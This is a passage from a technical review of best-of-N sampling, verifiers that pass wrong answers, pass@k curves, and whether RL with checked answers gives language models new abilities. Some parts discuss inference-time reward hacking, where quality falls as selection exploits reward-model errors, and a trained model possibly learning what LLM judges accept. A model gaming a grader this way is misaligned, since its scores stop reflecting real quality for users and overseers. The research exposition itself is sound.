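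Aminian and colleagues also compare soft and ordinary best-of-N. Their upper bound for the ordinary version depends on the reward model's largest error on any response, while the bound for the soft version uses an average that gives extra weight to large errors. The soft version's bound also has an extra term because it does not always choose the highest-scoring response. Its bound can therefore be better when the reward model makes rare but large mistakes, and it is worse when the reward model is perfect. A better upper bound does not guarantee better performance, so they also ran a small experiment, using OLMo-2 1B to generate responses and another language model to judge them. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N and soft selection reduced the decline, which is consistent with the theory.

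Regularised best-of-N returns the response with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for distance from the base model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* describes two versions. The first measures distance by KL divergence, which for a policy that always returns y is −log π(y|x). Subtracting this adds the response's log-probability to its score, so this version combines a reward model with the simplest self-reward and, like that self-reward, can favour short responses. The second uses the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance between y and the base model's responses. It favours a response that resembles the others, much as a majority vote does.

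Another variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with ordinary and soft best-of-N in an artificial example where the true reward is known. The average number of samples in Best-of-Poisson can take any value, so it can be tuned more finely than a whole number N. Past some point, more optimisation still hurts, so the user has to find a suitable average.

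### Verifiers that pass wrong answers

A verifier that only accepts or rejects responses causes a different problem. All accepted responses tie, so a wrong one cannot outrank a right one. If the user keeps sampling until something passes, accuracy on a problem does not collapse as N grows. It levels off at the share of passing responses that are right:

r/(r + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the chance that a sample is correct, and f is the chance that the verifier accepts an incorrect one. We assume the verifier accepts every correct sample. This limit is below 100% unless f is zero or the model is always correct.

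Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit for programming. They used the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, as verifiers. They then ran the passing programs against the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

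To explain the results, Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model with settings based on Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of problems are easy (r = 0.87), the rest are hard (r = 0.13), and f is 0.25 for both. Accuracy is then limited to 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones, or 72% overall. A single sample is right 56% of the time, so resampling helps, but even unlimited resampling leaves 28% of problems with a wrong program that passes the tests.

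The errors build up because the problems still unsolved after a few attempts are mostly hard. In the same model, one rejection lowers the chance that a problem is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. The best policy is to stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and to make no attempts if it does ten times as much harm.

Experiments with real samples gave similar results. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even when the compute used was ignored. With smaller penalties, the best number varied widely and could be much higher for the Code Llama models.

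Weaker models also more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests. Several could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt with any number of samples, because their passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Much of this effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems analysed, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right. Using the original tests both to select and to grade the programs would have hidden these errors entirely.

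A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs has no such limit. If it rejects some valid proofs, the user needs more samples, but any proof it accepts is still correct.

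## More reliable answers or new abilities

With a perfect checker, a user can keep sampling until a right answer appears, so the only remaining limit is how often the model produces one. Training can make the model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. It can also enable the model to solve problems it could not solve before. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single response, rises in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers compare the base and trained models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, over a range of k. If the base model catches up as k grows, they conclude that training mostly made the model succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve.

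### How two pass@k curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each with probability 0.1. After sharpening, the model solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

The sharpened model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but a user who has a checker and can draw seven or more samples is better off with the base model.

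On a single problem the curves cannot cross, because the model with the higher success rate is ahead at every k. A real crossing on a benchmark therefore means that training lowered the success rate on at least one problem, though the trained model may still be able to solve it. If the second problem's success rate had fallen only to 0.05, the base model would still lead at k = 50, by 99.5% to 96%, but both models would solve nearly everything with 200 samples.

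Lucky guesses can distort the comparison at large k. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. Guessing therefore explains few of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny.

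Any real test also stops after some number of samples, k, so a problem the model solves very rarely can look impossible. With unlimited samples at temperature 1, though, a language model would eventually write every correct solution, because it gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually do the same. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore means little without stating the number of samples.

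### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

The main dispute is whether reinforcement learning with checked answers mainly sharpens the base model or gives it new abilities. This training rewards a response when an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker accepts it. Because these rewards bring in outside information, the results do not show what a model could achieve without labels.

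Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. On all the mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher with few samples, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 samples. The base models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. By contrast, models trained on the output of a stronger teacher often solved problems that their base models did not.

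Part of the trained models' lead at small k may come from formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Such responses make the base models look worse at k = 1 but matter less when the models have many attempts.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found the same pattern using Lean, a proof checker that does not accept lucky guesses. They trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. Training raised pass@k for k up to 16, but the original model scored higher at large k.

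Their explanation starts from the arithmetic of pass@k. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more likely. For a theorem with a success rate of 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512 barely changes. For a theorem with a success rate of 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@k at large k therefore requires raising the probability of rare proofs. When He, Fried and Welleck ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their original probability, they found that GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs and almost never raised that of the least likely.

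GRPO's objective does not require this bias, and they attribute it to the optimiser's behaviour. They reduced it by giving likely proofs a smaller reward, so that the most probable correct proof earns about 0.75 and the least probable almost 1. Together with a stronger KL penalty, this substantially raised pass@k at large k but slightly lowered it at k = 1 and 2. *CoRPO* (2025) cites a different remedy. Penalising only wrong responses improved pass@k across the whole range of k, while reinforcing only correct ones reduced diversity. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from the training method rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

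### A gap that remained at 256 samples

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuxSpec*. They trained models to write formal specifications, which state precisely what inputs a program accepts and what outputs count as correct. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on examples, many of them generated by larger models, then applied reinforcement learning. Given 256 samples per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of 300 test problems at least once, and the model after reinforcement learning solved 96.3%. With only eight samples, the model after reinforcement learning already exceeded 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model never solved, while the fine-tuned model solved one that it did not.

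The reward may help explain the difference. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from a problem if every sample fails. Every sample failed in 37% of the groups the model drew while learning to write specifications, but most of these groups still supplied a training signal because Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for output that compiled or passed some of the checks. They also trained the model to repair its own failed attempts.

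The comparison is with the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started, so it does not show whether the trained model can solve problems that the original Qwen model could not. The gap also narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, partly because the better model had few problems left to solve. Training and testing used the same criteria for a correct specification, including the verdicts of language-model judges, so some of the gain could come from learning what the judges accept. In an expert review of 100 accepted specifications, ten were wrong. However, pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that uses reference specifications and no judges.

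Wang and colleagues cite an earlier report that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak. Their own fine-tuned starting model was weak, writing an acceptable specification only 18.7% of the time.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Stronger starting models seem to gain little reach. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length before answering. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

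- **Finishing** is the change from completing an answer within the token limit more or less often.
- **Reliability** is the change in how often a finished answer is right.
- **Reach** is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the roles are reversed.

The subtraction matters because a model can miss a problem eight times by bad luck.

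With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. Much of this gain disappears when the starting model has enough tokens to finish. On problems chosen because training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

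Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. In 22 of the other 34 cases, the difference between the models did not recur when both answered again, and in nine the answers differed only in form, which left three real failures. Yang read the remaining 23 cases without further sampling and found two more. Only five of the 144 therefore held up as problems that the starting model got wrong in substance every time.

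Eight samples are few, but the further sampling strengthens the conclusion. Net reach can still understate change, because problems gained and lost cancel out. The findings also come from models that had already learned to reason from strong teachers, and mostly from physics, which made up little of their reinforcement training. One of the 20 models had trained for 3,000 steps, far longer than many others, and it accounted for two of the five confirmed cases. But across the models, longer training did not predict more reach.

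### Whether a higher pass@1 must have a price

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that the curves must cross under certain conditions. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model picks at random from several strategies, which are the same for every problem. Training can only change how often the language model picks each strategy.

Suppose strategy A always solves two of three problems, strategy B always solves the third, and neither solves anything else. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training raises A's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 63%, but pass@10 falls to 88% because the model rarely uses B.

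Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any training that raises pass@1 makes at least one problem harder for the model. The base model can overtake the trained model on pass@k at large k only if the hardest problems also become harder. Liu proves that they do if only strategies with below-average success can solve them.

The first condition is hard to meet because real models also give probability to approaches that never work. Moving that probability elsewhere loses no correct answers, which fits the earlier result that mild sharpening can raise pass@k. In the two-problem example, the base model fails 90% of the time on both problems, so training could raise both success rates at once. Liu's claim that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve also depends on a fixed list of strategies, so the theorem no longer applies if training teaches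 the model a new one. Wang and colleagues found 33 problems gained and one lost, which is hard to describe as a sacrifice for a higher pass@1.

### Lost diversity after self-training

Similar narrowing occurs when a model trains on its own selected answers. In *Progress or Regress*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three open models for up to five rounds, using fine-tuning on correct responses, preference training on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or the two in alternation. They drew 50 responses per training question and marked them with an answer key, so this training also used outside information. Accuracy generally rose for several rounds before levelling off or falling slightly.

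Mistral-7B got some test problems wrong after the first round and right after a later one. Given up to 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. This proves little for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, because the model could reach the right answer by guessing repeatedly. For the mathematics and programming problems, it is better evidence that the later rounds mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

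The model's responses also became more alike with each round, in their wording, their meaning and the equations they used. This happened with all three methods and for both right and wrong responses. Less variety may do no harm among right responses, but on problems the model gets wrong, it means a user has less to gain from drawing more samples.

Training on GSM8K with fine-tuning or the alternating method lowered accuracy on harder algebra problems from MATH. Preference training raised overall accuracy on those problems but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Wu and colleagues conclude that it helped on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. Their measure does not establish this, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75% on the easiest problems and from 20% to 22% on the hardest, the measure would get worse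 even though the model had improved on both.

Diversity can fall even when training does not reward correctness. Wang and colleagues trained their 9B model to match a 27B model's token probabilities on responses the smaller model had written. On the easier Verina problems, pass@1 rose from 39.8% to 44.7%, but pass@4 fell from 75.9% to 63.0%. On the researchers' own test set, the share of problems for which the model gave near-duplicate specifications rose from 0.3% to 40.7%. Training a model on its own confidence can end in collapse, as the experiments with majority-vote rewards showed.

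### Going beyond resampling

Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, because every sample comes from the same distribution. Feedback avoids this limit by changing the prompt for the next attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time on its first attempt, but 20% of the time on its second if someone points out the mistake in the first. With this feedback, at least one of the two attempts would be correct about 20% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for two independent samples.

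The difficulty is getting useful feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from the observation that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can compare an attempt with a reference solution. Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier to imitate a copy of itself that could see the reference. At test time, the verifier works without the reference. It accepts or rejects each attempt and comments on it, and the generator revises rejected attempts for up to 20 rounds.

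One experiment tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. Accuracy after the last round was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems that the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, the trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5%. That is still low, but the much larger Qwen3-32B scored only 2.7% without a verifier.

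Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with best-of-N, using the same verifier and the same number of attempts. Revision did better for two of the three generators, but not for the third, where best-of-N did better. That generator had been trained with reinforcement learning only to give good first answers and had never learned to use comments.

Wang and colleagues found a larger advantage on 75 competition programming problems. Their 27B model wrote an acceptable specification for 61.3% of the problems in 16 independent attempts, and for 82.7% in up to 16 attempts with feedback from the compiler and judges. The 61.3% counts every problem with at least one acceptable attempt (pass@16), so even a perfect selector could not have raised it. When the model received only compiler messages and stopped as soon as its output compiled, it reached 44.0%, so the gain depended on the judges' comments.

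Training a model to revise its answers can also improve its first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator to revise using the verifier's comments after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Its first-attempt accuracy, with no verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of further ordinary training brought no gain. Most of the improvement remained when the generator commented on its own work without reference solutions, but the reward still came from checked answers.

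Repeated rounds of training can also achieve more than sampling from the original model, because each round changes the distribution being sampled. Suppose the original model solves a problem in one of every million samples. Drawing 4,000 samples from that fixed model would find a solution 0.4% of the time. If each round of training on easier problems raised the success rate tenfold, the rate would be one in a thousand after three rounds, and the next 1,000 samples would find a solution 63% of the time. The model could then train on that solution.

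This depends on whether practice on some problems helps with others. In the Lean experiment, the original model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems with 32 samples each. A model that kept learning as it went proved up to 8,065. It was given each theorem only once, so learning from earlier theorems must have helped with later ones. Yang found no such transfer in a small run with an 8B model. Training repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems raised its success rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but did not change it on 293 other hard problems.

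### What counts as a new ability

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.001 to 0.9. Before training, a user needed about 1,000 attempts on average and a checker to recognise the success. Without a checker, the user could not have told the right answer from the wrong ones, so for most purposes the model could not solve the problem. The change is more striking for a task that needs three such successes in a row, where the chance rises from one in a billion to 73%. A sensible definition of ability has to include some limit on compute, because if any probability above zero counted, a program that typed at random would have every ability.

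The reply is that the base model often succeeds within a practical number of samples. Yue and colleagues found correct answers with 128 or 1,024 samples, and when that many are enough, training is closer to saving compute than to teaching a new skill. In the three-step example, the base model needs about 3,000 attempts instead of a billion if a checker can test each step separately. Making existing successes more frequent can also add very little once a model solves on its first attempt everything that its base model solved in 1,000.

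Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability, and specifying the number of attempts and the checker resolves that part. With one attempt and no checker, the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, but with 1,000 attempts and a perfect checker, it may solve nothing new and may solve fewer problems. The factual question is whether training can keep extending the model to problems that the base model would not solve in any realistic number of attempts. The 33 problems in the experiment by Wang and colleagues are candidates, but the fine-tuned model failed 256 times on each, which is consistent with a success rate on any one of them that is close to 1% or practically zero.
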